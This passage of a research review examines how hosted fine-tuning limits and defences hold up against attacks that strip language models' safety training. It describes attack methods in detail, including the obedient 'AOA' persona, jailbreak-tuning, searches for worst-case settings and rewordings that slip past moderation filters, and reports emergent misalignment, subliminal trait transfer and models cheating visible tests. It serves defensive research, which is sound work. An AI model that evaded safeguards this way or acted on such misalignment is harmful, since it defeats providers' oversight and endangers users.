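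According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and their colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can produce this effect. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced it by training a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on risky financial advice. They used the earlier work's learning rate of 0.00002 and α of 256. The effect's strength depended heavily on superficial features of the data, such as answer length.

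Rao and colleagues also trained a rank-32 adapter with an α of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. The rank-1 adapter had four times the α and twice the learning rate, so it could change any one weight about eight times as far in an early step. A provider that limited customers to rank 1 but let them choose α would have allowed the more aggressive set-up.

Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. Rao and colleagues also gave their models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect. The models mainly gave bad answers to innocent questions, which a test of refusals would miss.

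In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared several adapter ranks on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. Another model judged the answers.

| Training method | Answers that were coherent and misaligned |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
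| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt say that only rank varied between the LoRA jobs, so differences in step size could explain part of the trend. The low result for full fine-tuning is more reliable because they tried three learning rates and up to three epochs, and misalignment among coherent prose answers never exceeded 1.6%.

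The pattern is not general, however. Models with 7 billion and 14 billion weights showed little misalignment at any rank. Full fine-tuning of the 32-billion-weight model on openly harmful medical advice, instead of insecure code, produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time, so a provider could not prevent emergent misalignment by requiring full fine-tuning.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues controlled for step size more carefully. They studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They told a Qwen model that it loved cats and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on 25,800 of these sequences and asked the copy to name its favourite animal.

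The copy named cats 87% of the time after fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. When the researchers chose the best learning rate for each rank, the effect declined steadily from rank 1 to rank 256.

In an earlier study, Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank and found that the trait transferred most strongly at middle ranks. Feng, Springer and colleagues reproduced that result but showed that it was misleading, because the smallest adapters had barely learned anything at a learning rate that was too low for them.

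Rank had a weaker effect in two other settings, where the researchers hid a preference in ordinary answers or in pairs of preferred and rejected answers. As rank rose, transfer fell in some cases and stayed roughly flat in others. But where the preference transferred at all, it transferred more strongly with small adapters than with full fine-tuning.

The likely reason is that a small adapter favours simple changes. Full fine-tuning can fit thousands of number sequences, or the details of insecure code, without changing much else. A rank-1 adapter has to fit all the examples by turning one pattern up or down. If the model already has a pattern for liking cats or for acting maliciously, turning it up may fit many examples at once. Drake and Eberstadt found evidence of this in the weights. On insecure code, LoRA's changes lined up with the model's "misaligned persona" about 3.7 times as much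 as random changes would, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning.

Other ways of limiting how far a model can change had a similar effect. With a penalty on large changes, a rank-256 adapter transferred the trait about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 adapter. In DPO, raising beta, which keeps the model closer to its starting version, also strengthened the transfer. A higher minimum for beta could therefore help preserve refusals while making hidden traits more likely to spread.

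The traits in this study were simple, such as a favourite animal, and more complex traits may need higher ranks. The amount of data mattered too. With 500,000 examples, the cat preference transferred strongly at every rank and under full fine-tuning. Still, companies often train on text written by other models, and a very low rank limit could make their own models more likely to pick up unintended traits from it.

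### Freezing the layers that seem to control refusal

A provider could also freeze some of the model's layers so that customers' training cannot change them. The obvious ones to freeze are those that seem to produce refusals.

Lee and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models with between 7 billion and 14 billion weights. They attacked each model with a rank-16 adapter, then replaced the attacked model's internal activity with the original's, one layer at a time. In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, doing this at around layer 17 of 32 restored refusals, so they froze every layer up to that point and repeated the attack on the rest.

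With 100 harmful examples, freezing layers failed to protect any of the six models. Llama had refused at least 92% of harmful requests before the attack and at most 1% afterwards. The damage had moved, so the researchers now had to restore the original activity at layer 27 or 28 to bring refusals back.

A language model processes text one layer after another, so a refusal signal that remains after the early layers must still pass through the later ones, which an attacker can train to suppress it. Lee and colleagues found that removing the refusal direction at only the final layer eliminated refusals.

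They also tried freezing the bands of middle layers that Li and colleagues identified as "safety layers" in 2025. In four models, this protected refusals no better than freezing the same number of layers elsewhere. Li and colleagues had tested their method on ordinary data and backdoors, not against an attacker using openly harmful examples.

Refusal counts understate how useful freezing was, though. The table gives the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled unsafe after training on 100 harmful examples. Each range covers three runs.

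| Layers the attacker could train | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | Tulu 3, 8 billion | OLMo 2, 13 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93–98% | 89–94% | 89–95% | 92–98% |
| Only those above the frozen ones | 89–92% | 53–74% | 23–63% | 65–84% |
| Last four | 70–75% | 3–28% | 1–3% | 0–2% |
| First four | 90–94% | 77–95% | 78–94% | 60–74% |

Restricting training to the last four layers prevented most unsafe answers in three of these models, although two of the three almost stopped refusing. The position of the trainable layers mattered more than their number, since attacks that trained the first four layers still worked. This is the most promising result for layer limits, but it did not hold for Llama, and an attacker could use more than 100 examples.

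Freezing works better against accidental contamination than against deliberate attacks, because an attacker could include more harmful examples. On Llama, freezing preserved refusals after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the model still refused between 74% and 92% of harmful requests and learned the intended task. When 15 were harmful, it refused no more than 14%.

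### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

If safety occupied its own subspace, a set of directions in the weights that ordinary tasks don't use, a provider could block or remove changes in those directions instead of freezing whole layers. It could do this without interfering with the customer's training.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after alignment training to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay in those directions.

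Removing the supposed safety directions made the models less harmful but also worse at mathematics. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness about as much, with less loss of mathematical ability. The researchers concluded that the supposed safety directions strongly affect learning of any kind. *SaLoRA* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this overlap between safety and other learning. If harmless prompts also activate the weights involved in safety, training on those prompts will generally change those weights.

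*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. It added safety to a Llama model with a LoRA adapter whose main directions barely overlapped with those of the original weights. This shows that a developer can keep safety training fairly separate from the original weights. It does not show that a customer's later training will leave the adapter's directions unchanged, or that it cannot override the refusals by changing other directions.

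*CSULoRA* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the parts of a finished adapter that overlap with the directions of alignment training. The method substantially reduced attack success and kept most of what the model had learned. But the paper acknowledges that these directions are only a proxy for safety and may be mixed with other learning. Such repairs may be worth applying to customers' jobs, but providers should not assume that attackers cannot get around them.

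### Fixing rank, α and target modules together

Limiting rank alone does not limit the size of the weight changes. If the provider also fixes α and the target modules (the matrices that get an adapter), a cap on the learning rate and the number of steps limits how far each weight can move. Fixing these settings also leaves the provider fewer combinations to test before choosing that cap. OpenAI and Google do not let customers choose α or target modules, but a learning-rate multiplier with no maximum has much the same effect as letting customers choose α.

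Limiting these settings can also make damage easier to repair. Lee and colleagues separated each adapter's weight change into independent patterns and removed the two largest. In four models trained for three epochs with adapters only on the attention matrices, this restored refusals to between 76% and 100%. Two changes that a provider could prohibit made the repair less effective on Llama. Adding adapters to the other matrices lowered the refusal rate after repair from 99% of its original level to 74%, and training for eight epochs instead of three lowered it to 35%.

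Lee and colleagues completely defeated the repair by adding a term to the loss that spread the weight change over more patterns. Customers of a managed service cannot edit the loss, but customers who write their own training loop often can. The repair also removes some of the benefit of fine-tuning. In files that mixed harmful and ordinary examples, the mildest repair that worked kept 98% of the improvement in predicting the customer's answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely the model's own answers matched them.

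Fixing the adapter's rank and α would not stop an attack like the one on gpt-oss-20b, which used values that a provider might well choose itself. A cap on training steps could stop it only if the cap were too tight for many honest customers. The attack took 580 steps on average at a learning rate of 0.0001, while a single pass through the Dolly dataset takes 900 steps at a batch size of 16.

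## Should customers write the system prompts used in training?

Providers should generally let customers write the system prompts in their training examples. A ban would be easy to get around and would make fine-tuning less useful to honest customers. Providers get more protection by controlling the text that comes before each request once the tuned model is in use, although this protection weakens as the training data gets more harmful.

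### Two places for a system prompt

A customer can put a system prompt in each training example. When people use the tuned model, the customer or the provider can put the same prompt or a different one before each user's message.

The training prompt doesn't count toward the loss, but it affects what the model learns. For each example, training lowers

loss = −log p(answer | system prompt, user's message)

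where p is the probability the model gives the answer after reading the prompt and the message. Training therefore makes the answer more likely after that particular prompt. The change usually carries over to other prompts too, but often less strongly.

The identity-shifting attack by Qi and colleagues relies on the customer writing the system prompt. Its training examples share a prompt that calls the model an obedient agent named AOA and tells it to follow the user's instructions without deviation. The prompt alone did not jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 2, which complied with harmful requests only after training on the examples.

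The researchers kept the training prompt for these tests and began each harmful request with "AOA, execute my instruction", as in training. An attacker would do the same, but the results don't show how the model would respond to someone who used it without the training prompt. Training can make a behaviour depend on a particular prompt, so a safety test run without that prompt may miss the behaviour.

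### Leaving the safety prompt out of training

Developers often add a safety prompt to a model in use. Meta's recommended prompt for Llama 2, for example, tells the model to be helpful, respectful and honest, and to answer safely. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that also including this prompt in the training examples makes the model less safe, though a careful customer might do so to make training match use.

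The researchers trained two versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, one with Meta's system prompt and one without it, on school mathematics problems for six epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. They then tested each version with and without the prompt on 400 harmful requests from four categories in which fine-tuned models often fail. The table counts only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst score.

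| Safety prompt in training | Safety prompt in use | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained | No | 2.8% | 20.3% |
| Not trained | Yes | 0% | 6.5% |
| No | No | 11.0% | 33.4% |
| No | Yes | 1.1% | 30.0% |
| Yes | No | 6.8% | 31.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 18.1% | 33.5% |

Including the safety prompt in both training and deployment gave the worst safety result. Adding it only in deployment cut harmful answers from 18.1% to 1.1%, but lowered the mathematics score by 3.5 percentage points.

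A plausible reason is that the training file pairs the safety prompt with thousands of ordinary, helpful answers and no refusals, so the model may learn that the prompt has little to do with refusing. Lyu and colleagues say the mechanism is not yet well understood.

The same approach worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The rate of harmful answers fell from 27.0% with the safety prompt in both training and use to 4.5% with it only in use, while mathematics accuracy hardly changed (73.1% and 72.4%). For Llama 2 trained on OpenOrca, a large set of general instructions, the rate of harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 2.5%.

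Using different prompts in training and deployment is not enough by itself to prevent harmful answers. The Llama 2 model trained on mathematics without a safety prompt gave harmful answers 20.5% of the time when the researchers used it with the standard Alpaca prompt, which contains no safety instructions. They also could not fully restore the safety of a model trained under Meta's safety prompt by switching to a different safety prompt in deployment.

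Lyu and colleagues also compared their method with stopping training early. When the training and serving prompts matched, harmful answers generally increased as the model got better at mathematics. When the safety prompt was used only when serving the model, harmful answers stayed low throughout training. For an honest customer, this method is better than a tight cap on epochs.

OpenAI's advice to include the best-performing instructions in every training example makes sense for instructions about format or role, but these results suggest that customers should leave safety instructions out of the training examples and add them back when using the model. Few customers are likely to know this, so the provider could add a safety prompt when it serves the model.

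### A secret prefix for safety examples

*Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a backdoor as a defence, with a trigger that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The provider generates a secret string of 150 random tokens as the trigger. It adds a few safety examples to the customer's file, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal, and puts the string at the start of each example's system prompt. After training, the provider puts the same string before every request.

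The researchers tested this against 100 harmful examples, using only 11 safety examples. Their attack success rates come from keyword matching:

| What the provider added | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.9% | 75.6% |
| 11 safety examples | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| 11 safety examples with the secret prefix | 3.6% | 14.9% |

The untuned models had rates of 3.3% and 5.5%, so the prefix restored almost all of Llama 2's safety and most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. With the prefix, neither model was noticeably worse at general tasks than after the attack alone.

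The prefix protects the model only if it is present both in training and in use. When the researchers removed it from requests to the protected Llama 2, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding it to requests to a model trained on ordinary safety examples made almost no difference.

The method also worked when the harmful examples were mixed with useful data. With 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time without protection and 10.6% with the prefix. The quality score for the summaries fell slightly, from 0.48 to 0.46.

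An attacker who knew the prefix could put it in the harmful training examples and weaken the prefix's link with refusals. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly because a meaningful sentence would be easier to guess. Random tokens also worked better than using Meta's safety prompt as the prefix, with which attacks still succeeded 7.6% of the time. But the model reads the prefix with every request, so an attacker might get the model to repeat it. Generating a new prefix for each job would limit the damage from a leak.

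### How well do these methods hold up?

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes both methods as current defences, but an independent comparison in *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses in each. Yi, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models to label film reviews, using files of 1,000 examples, of which 5% to 25% were harmful. A safety classifier then judged the models' answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The table gives the average share of answers judged unsafe across the files.

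| Defence | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | Llama 3, 8 billion | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| Safety prompt only in use | 11.7% | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| Secret prefix, with 100 safety examples | 15.2% | 6.0% | 42.1% |

The prefix was the better defence on Llama but almost useless on Qwen, so a provider would have to test it on every model it hosts. The safety prompt was more consistent, but it lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on mathematics and 3.7 points on sorting news articles. The prefix barely lowered accuracy on either task.

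Both methods weakened as the harmful share of the file rose. On Gemma, raising it from 5% to 25% increased unsafe answers from 3.7% to 19.7% with the safety prompt, and from 5.0% to 22.5% with the prefix. Both rates are still far below the 53.8% without a defence, but an attacker could submit a file that was entirely harmful.

Yi and colleagues got better results by changing the training itself. Their method compares the gradient from the customer's data with one from safety examples. When the two conflict, it removes the part of the customer's gradient that opposes the safety gradient. This kept the average rate of unsafe answers between 2.9% and 5.8% for all three models, but it takes considerably more computing power than ordinary fine-tuning.

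There is still little evidence on prompts, given how many ways they can be combined. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues listed the system prompt, in both training and use, among the factors researchers still needed to explore.

### Why honest customers need their own prompts

A customer who wants a polite support agent or answers in a fixed format will usually describe this in a system prompt. Training with that prompt makes the model better at following it, but using a different prompt after training can reduce accuracy. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 solved 34.0% of mathematics problems when it was fine-tuned and tested with the same prompt template. It solved 6.1% when tested with a different template, down from 15.3% with that template before fine-tuning.

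Ordinary prompts for ordinary tasks also seem fairly safe. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on seven datasets with clear right answers, such as multiple-choice questions. With each dataset's usual prompt, the tuned model complied with none of the plain harmful requests in AdvBench. But AdvBench is an easy test, and Lyu and colleagues' mathematics model, trained and used without a safety prompt, complied with 0.3% of its requests but 11.0% of their harder set.

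Customers can use training prompts to prevent unwanted side effects. In inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the customer leaves it out when using the tuned model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without that prompt, the tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

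The loss formula may explain why this works. After an instruction to speak Spanish, the model already gives Spanish a high probability, so the Spanish in the answer adds little to the loss. Training should therefore do little to make the model speak Spanish in general. The capital letters still have a low probability, so the model learns to produce them.

The same technique reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The model still learned to write insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to unrelated questions. A similar prompt that described a coding assistant did not help.

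Inoculation does not remove the behaviour completely, and Tan and colleagues found that some other system prompts could still bring it out fairly easily. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that small changes in wording can matter a great deal. When they tried to stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers to mathematics problems, the training instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

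Wichers and colleagues also compared inoculation with adding a corrective instruction only when the trained model is used. They trained a model on code written to pass one visible test without solving the general problem. Every inoculation instruction they tried reduced this cheating more than the corrective instruction did. A provider that controls only the serving prompt therefore can't achieve everything a customer might with a training prompt.

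### What would each restriction stop?

Forbidding custom system prompts in training would stop the identity-shifting attack in its original form. But an attacker could put the same text in the user's message, and the provider cannot forbid user messages. The attacker may not need a persona at all. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions about everyday physical tasks as instructions, with a full reply to each. Training GPT-3.5 on these examples raised its attack success rate on AdvBench from 0% to 29.4%. A ban would therefore inconvenience honest customers much more than attackers.

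Fixing the serving prompt works better against accidents. The provider can put a safety prompt in front of the customer's own prompt rather than replace it, so the customer keeps control over role and tone. Lyu and colleagues did this with a model trained on medical conversations. The model gave harmful answers 1.5% of the time when the safety prompt was used only in serving, compared with 3.8% when it was also in the training examples.

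An attacker who knew the provider's safety prompt could copy it into the training file. Training on even harmless mathematics examples that contained the prompt weakened its effect, so harmful examples would presumably weaken it more. The provider could reject files that contain its exact prompt, but an attacker could submit a paraphrase.

A secret prefix makes copying harder and can protect at least some models against openly harmful data. It adds 150 tokens to every request and requires a small amount of extra training. Neither a fixed prompt nor a prefix helps if the service gives the customer the trained weights, because the customer can then run the model without the prompt or prefix.

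Screening prompts would catch crude attempts to change the model's identity, but current filters miss subtler ones. When Eiras and colleagues combined the everyday questions with a version of the obedient-agent template, the attack success rate against GPT-3.5 rose to 56.0%, while the model's accuracy on the questions stayed slightly above that of the untuned model. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any dataset they altered. The researchers think that checking the data's structure could find such templates, since the same wording recurs across examples.

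A stricter screen would also block useful prompts. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was one of the most effective inoculation prompts, even though it looks like an attack. A game developer might also need a villain's persona for innocent reasons.

A provider could use unusual prompts to write better safety examples instead of rejecting them. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite standard refusals to match the format and style of the customer's file. Mixing in 10% rewritten examples reduced GPT-3.5's attack success rate to 0% for every version of the everyday questions, including the obedient-agent one. With the same proportion of ordinary safety examples, the attack success rate for that version was 23.9%. The provider would have to rewrite the safety examples for each job, and an attacker might design a file that misleads the model doing the rewriting.

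## Do the limits hold against someone who searches for the best attack inside them?

The limits probably don't hold against an attacker who searches for the best attack inside them, unless they are very tight and the provider has also hardened the model against fine-tuning attacks. Even then, the best results come from tests in which only 2% of the training data was harmful, and a real attacker can choose a much larger share. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which researchers can attack as often as they like without going through a provider.

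### The worst case a limit allows

Most experiments on training settings measure a particular attack at settings the researchers chose. A provider deciding on a limit needs to know the worst-case attack success, which is the highest attack success rate that any permitted combination of data and settings can produce:

worst case = maximum of H(D, s) over all training files D and all permitted settings s

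H(D, s) is the attack success rate after training on file D at settings s. An attacker has little use for a ruined model, so it makes sense to count only training jobs that leave the model's general ability above some minimum.

The default settings are one of the permitted combinations, so an attack's success rate at the defaults cannot exceed its rate at the worst permitted settings, but it can be far lower. In the tests of PATCHER, one attack almost always failed at first but often succeeded when the learning rate was five times higher.

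The figures in the next table are invented. They show how often an attack with one training file might succeed at different settings.

| Learning rate | 50 steps | 250 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4% | 30% | 72% |
| 0.00005 | 28% | 74% | 85% |
| 0.0002 | 68% | 83% | 80% |

Suppose the default is 250 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. A provider that tests only the default will measure 30%, but the worst case is 85%. Capping only the learning rate, at 0.00001, lowers the worst case to just 72%, because the attacker can train for longer. Capping only the training length, at 50 steps, lowers it to 68%, because the attacker can raise the learning rate. Using both caps lowers it to 4%.

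That last figure holds only for this file. If another file succeeds 45% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 50 steps, the worst case under both caps is 45%. A provider can list every setting it permits but not every possible training file, so any search tends to underestimate the worst case. Failing to find a good attack does not show that none exists.

### An automated search

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst case on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They used nine methods of weakening a model's safety training, eight of which involve fine-tuning. For each fine-tuning method on each model, the software ran 40 training jobs, using the results of earlier jobs to choose settings for later ones. The learning rate could vary a thousandfold, the number of steps from 16 to 1,024, and the rank of any adapter from 8 to 64, while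 batch size stayed at 16.

The researchers scored the models' answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusals score 0, and answers that comply score higher the more specific and convincing they are. From each set of 40 jobs, they took the highest score among the jobs where the model kept at least 90% of its original result on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects.

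Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74, and the worst-case scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. The most effective method against 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the training examples. But an attacker would not have needed the best method, since the six malicious kinds of fine-tuning all had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84.

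Larger models were no safer. In a shorter search with only 64 harmful examples, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.93.

The search also covered training on harmless text from books. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, the average worst-case score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious attacks. Because the search was for the most damaging settings, 0.35 is a ceiling for accidental damage with this kind of data, and most honest customers would presumably do less.

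Some settings mattered much more than others. Letting the software choose between three optimisers produced no stronger attacks on a Llama 3.1 model. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.70. Without the floor on general ability, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

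These attackers had the weights and could train on entirely harmful files, which a host might screen out. However, the settings that mattered most were the learning rate and the length of training, and hosts leave both largely open. In 2023, Qi and colleagues needed to choose only the number of epochs.

A search of 40 jobs need not cost much on a hosted service either. Forty of Qi and colleagues' ten-example jobs would have cost under $8 in total. Larger files would raise the cost. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for five epochs on about 14,600 Alpaca examples, so 40 such jobs would cost about $700.

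An attacker searching on a hosted service has to send harmful requests to each tuned model to see whether the attack worked, and the provider may notice. Partway through Fraser and colleagues' tests, OpenAI warned them that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of test questions about promoting political beliefs. A provider could therefore make searching harder by limiting how many jobs a customer can run, or by looking for accounts that repeatedly train a model and then send it harmful requests.

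### Measuring a defence by the training it withstands

Some defences only delay an attack, and a limit on training could make them much more useful. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), Rosati and colleagues describe the attacker as having a limited training budget, measured in steps, and set out conditions that a defended model should meet.

The main condition is resistance. The defender sets a threshold, which is the highest harmfulness score it will tolerate. A model has strong resistance if no amount of harmful training pushes its score above the threshold, and weak resistance if doing so takes at least a certain number of training steps. The defender tries to make that number as large as possible.

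The defence must also leave the model about as capable as before, a condition the paper calls stability. It must generalise to harmful examples the defender did not have when building it, ideally including other kinds of harm. The last condition, trainability, is that the model should still learn harmless tasks in about the same number of steps. The paper treats trainability as optional because a model that cannot learn anything new is still protected from attack, but a company that sells fine-tuning needs its models to remain trainable.

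Weak resistance is worth much more to a host than to a publisher of open weights. Someone who downloads the model can keep training until the defence fails, so the publisher can only make the attack more expensive. A host can stop the job first. Suppose T is the smallest number of steps in which any permitted attack passes the threshold. The provider then needs a cap, N, for which

steps an honest job needs ≤ N < T

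T depends on the learning rate, so the provider has to cap that as well.

The gap between honest jobs and successful attacks may be small. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which Hossain and colleagues cite, put the resistance of the best defences at several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them, although papers on defences often report thousands or tens of thousands. An honest customer with 15,000 examples could stay under a cap of a few hundred steps by using large batches, but one with 100,000 examples probably could not.

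### Defences that work only at gentle settings

*Antidote* (Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) found that the effectiveness of four earlier defences depended heavily on the customer's settings. The provider applies Vaccine and RepNoise before the customer's job. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity during safety training so that the model learns to refuse despite the disturbance. RepNoise tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful text into noise. Lisa and LDIFS work during the job. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalises large changes to the weights. LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activity.

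The researchers safety-trained Llama 2 themselves and then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5,000 examples, 20% of them harmful and the rest school mathematics problems. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, and the second is the share of mathematics problems solved.

| Defence | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
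| None | 70.3%, 14.0% | 80.1%, 23.1% | 77.8%, 21.9% | 79.8%, 23.3% |
| Vaccine | 66.0%, 10.9% | 79.4%, 25.5% | 80.6%, 24.2% | 77.5%, 25.8% |
| RepNoise | 70.1%, 12.6% | 79.0%, 24.9% | 80.2%, 23.5% | 75.5%, 24.7% |
| Lisa | 55.0%, 5.7% | 64.4%, 13.6% | 73.2%, 21.9% | 77.3%, 24.7% |
| LDIFS | 56.1%, 4.8% | 59.0%, 5.4% | 68.5%, 6.1% | 78.5%, 14.1% |

The apparent protection from Lisa and LDIFS at low learning rates comes mostly from the model learning very little. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model with Lisa solved 13.6% of the problems and gave harmful answers 64.4% of the time. With no defence and a tenth of that learning rate, the model solved 14.0% and gave harmful answers 70.3% of the time. A provider could therefore get most of Lisa's benefit just by lowering the learning rate. With LDIFS, the model solved 14.1% of the problems and gave harmful answers 78.5% of the time, which is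 worse than no defence at about the same accuracy.

The number of epochs had a similar effect. After five epochs with Lisa, the model gave harmful answers 54.8% of the time but solved only 4.5% of the problems. After ten epochs, it solved 21.7%, and harmful answers rose to 71.5%. No cap on epochs would have let the model learn the task without losing its safety training, because both happened over the same epochs.

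The model was poorly protected before fine-tuning, which limits what these results can show. Even at a learning rate of 0.0000001, where it learned almost nothing, about half its answers to harmful requests were harmful.

Vaccine did much better in *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which also used Llama 2 and school mathematics, but with 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The tuned model gave harmful answers 45.8% of the time without a defence, 25.4% with Vaccine and 32.0% with RepNoise. The learning rate was 0.00002, twice the rate at which Vaccine had made almost no difference in the *Antidote* experiments. A cap on the learning rate would therefore not have been enough to make Vaccine effective in *Antidote*, where the files contained ten times as many harmful examples and the adapters had a rank of 256 instead of 32.

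Wang and colleagues tested the models at different points during training and found that the two with defences still became harmful, though more slowly than the undefended one. This is weak resistance, and a cap on training steps would help only if honest customers could finish fine-tuning before the defences failed.

Both papers propose repairing the model after the customer's job, so that protection depends less on the settings. The first paper's method, Antidote, zeroes the weights that seem most important for producing harmful answers. As the number of epochs rose from 1 to 40, the share of harmful answers stayed between 61.5% and 66.8%, compared with more than 76% without a defence. However, after 20 epochs the repaired model solved only 16.1% of problems, compared with 21.9% without the repair.

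During training, Panacea computes a small change to the weights that would most weaken the model's ability to imitate harmful examples, then adds it once training ends. With 10% harmful data, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 45.8% to 20.1% without lowering accuracy. With 20% harmful data, the rate after the repair was still 34.8%. Limits on settings could help repairs like these by reducing the damage they have to undo, but neither paper tests an attacker who knows about the repair and trains the model so that its harmful behavior survives it.

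### Do newer defences hold inside a cap?

Attacks at full strength still defeat the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested. They applied seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion weights and repeated the search. With four of them, including Booster, the average score after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended score on both the Llama 3 chat model and Qwen3. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored below 10% on MMLU-Pro, and attackers could still make them comply.

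The remaining defence, TAR, simulates attacks during safety training. Hossain and colleagues' own version lowered the average score on the Llama 3 chat model from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two models. They also tested a version released by TAR's developers. It lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

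They then tried something closer to a cap, limiting the attack to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They searched for the strongest attack within those limits and tuned two of the defences against it. Booster cut the score after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. A variant of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Without the limits, every defended model scored at least 0.82, however carefully the researchers had tuned the defence.

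The result on Qwen3 is the best evidence that a cap and a defence can work together, since Booster did very well inside the limits and failed outside them. But a host can enforce only the step limit. At a batch size of 16, 64 steps use 1,024 examples, and the host cannot ensure that only 2% of them, about 20, are harmful unless its filters catch the rest. The experiment does not show how well Booster would withstand 64 steps of entirely harmful data.

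In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when attackers depart from the settings a defence was built for. Their main tests used image generators that developers had protected against learning to imitate particular artists. They measured protection as the percentage by which the protected model's imitations fell short of those from an unprotected model trained the same way.

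Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the average protection across five artists from 20% to 3% for a defence called IMMA, and from 30% to 9% for another called CLAMP. At the higher rate, protection from a third defence, MIMA, averaged −5%, so the protected models learned the styles slightly better than the unprotected ones. Designing the defence around the higher learning rate did not restore its protection.

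Like the PATCHER results, this supports capping the learning rate at the value a defence was built for. But Li and colleagues also weakened the defences without changing any training settings. When they replaced the artist's name in the training captions with a description of the style, IMMA's average protection fell from 20% to 9%. In a smaller test with CLAMP on language models, one model gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time after an ordinary attack and 14.3% of the time when the researchers added random text to the training requests. A customer of a hosted service could make either change, and limits on learning rate or steps would not prevent it.

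Some of their other attacks would not work through a hosted service. In one, the attacker rescales some of the weights before training, which changes the effect of later updates but not the model's current behaviour. Only someone who has the weights can do this, so a host is safer than a publisher of open weights even when both use the same defence.

### How reliable are the measurements?

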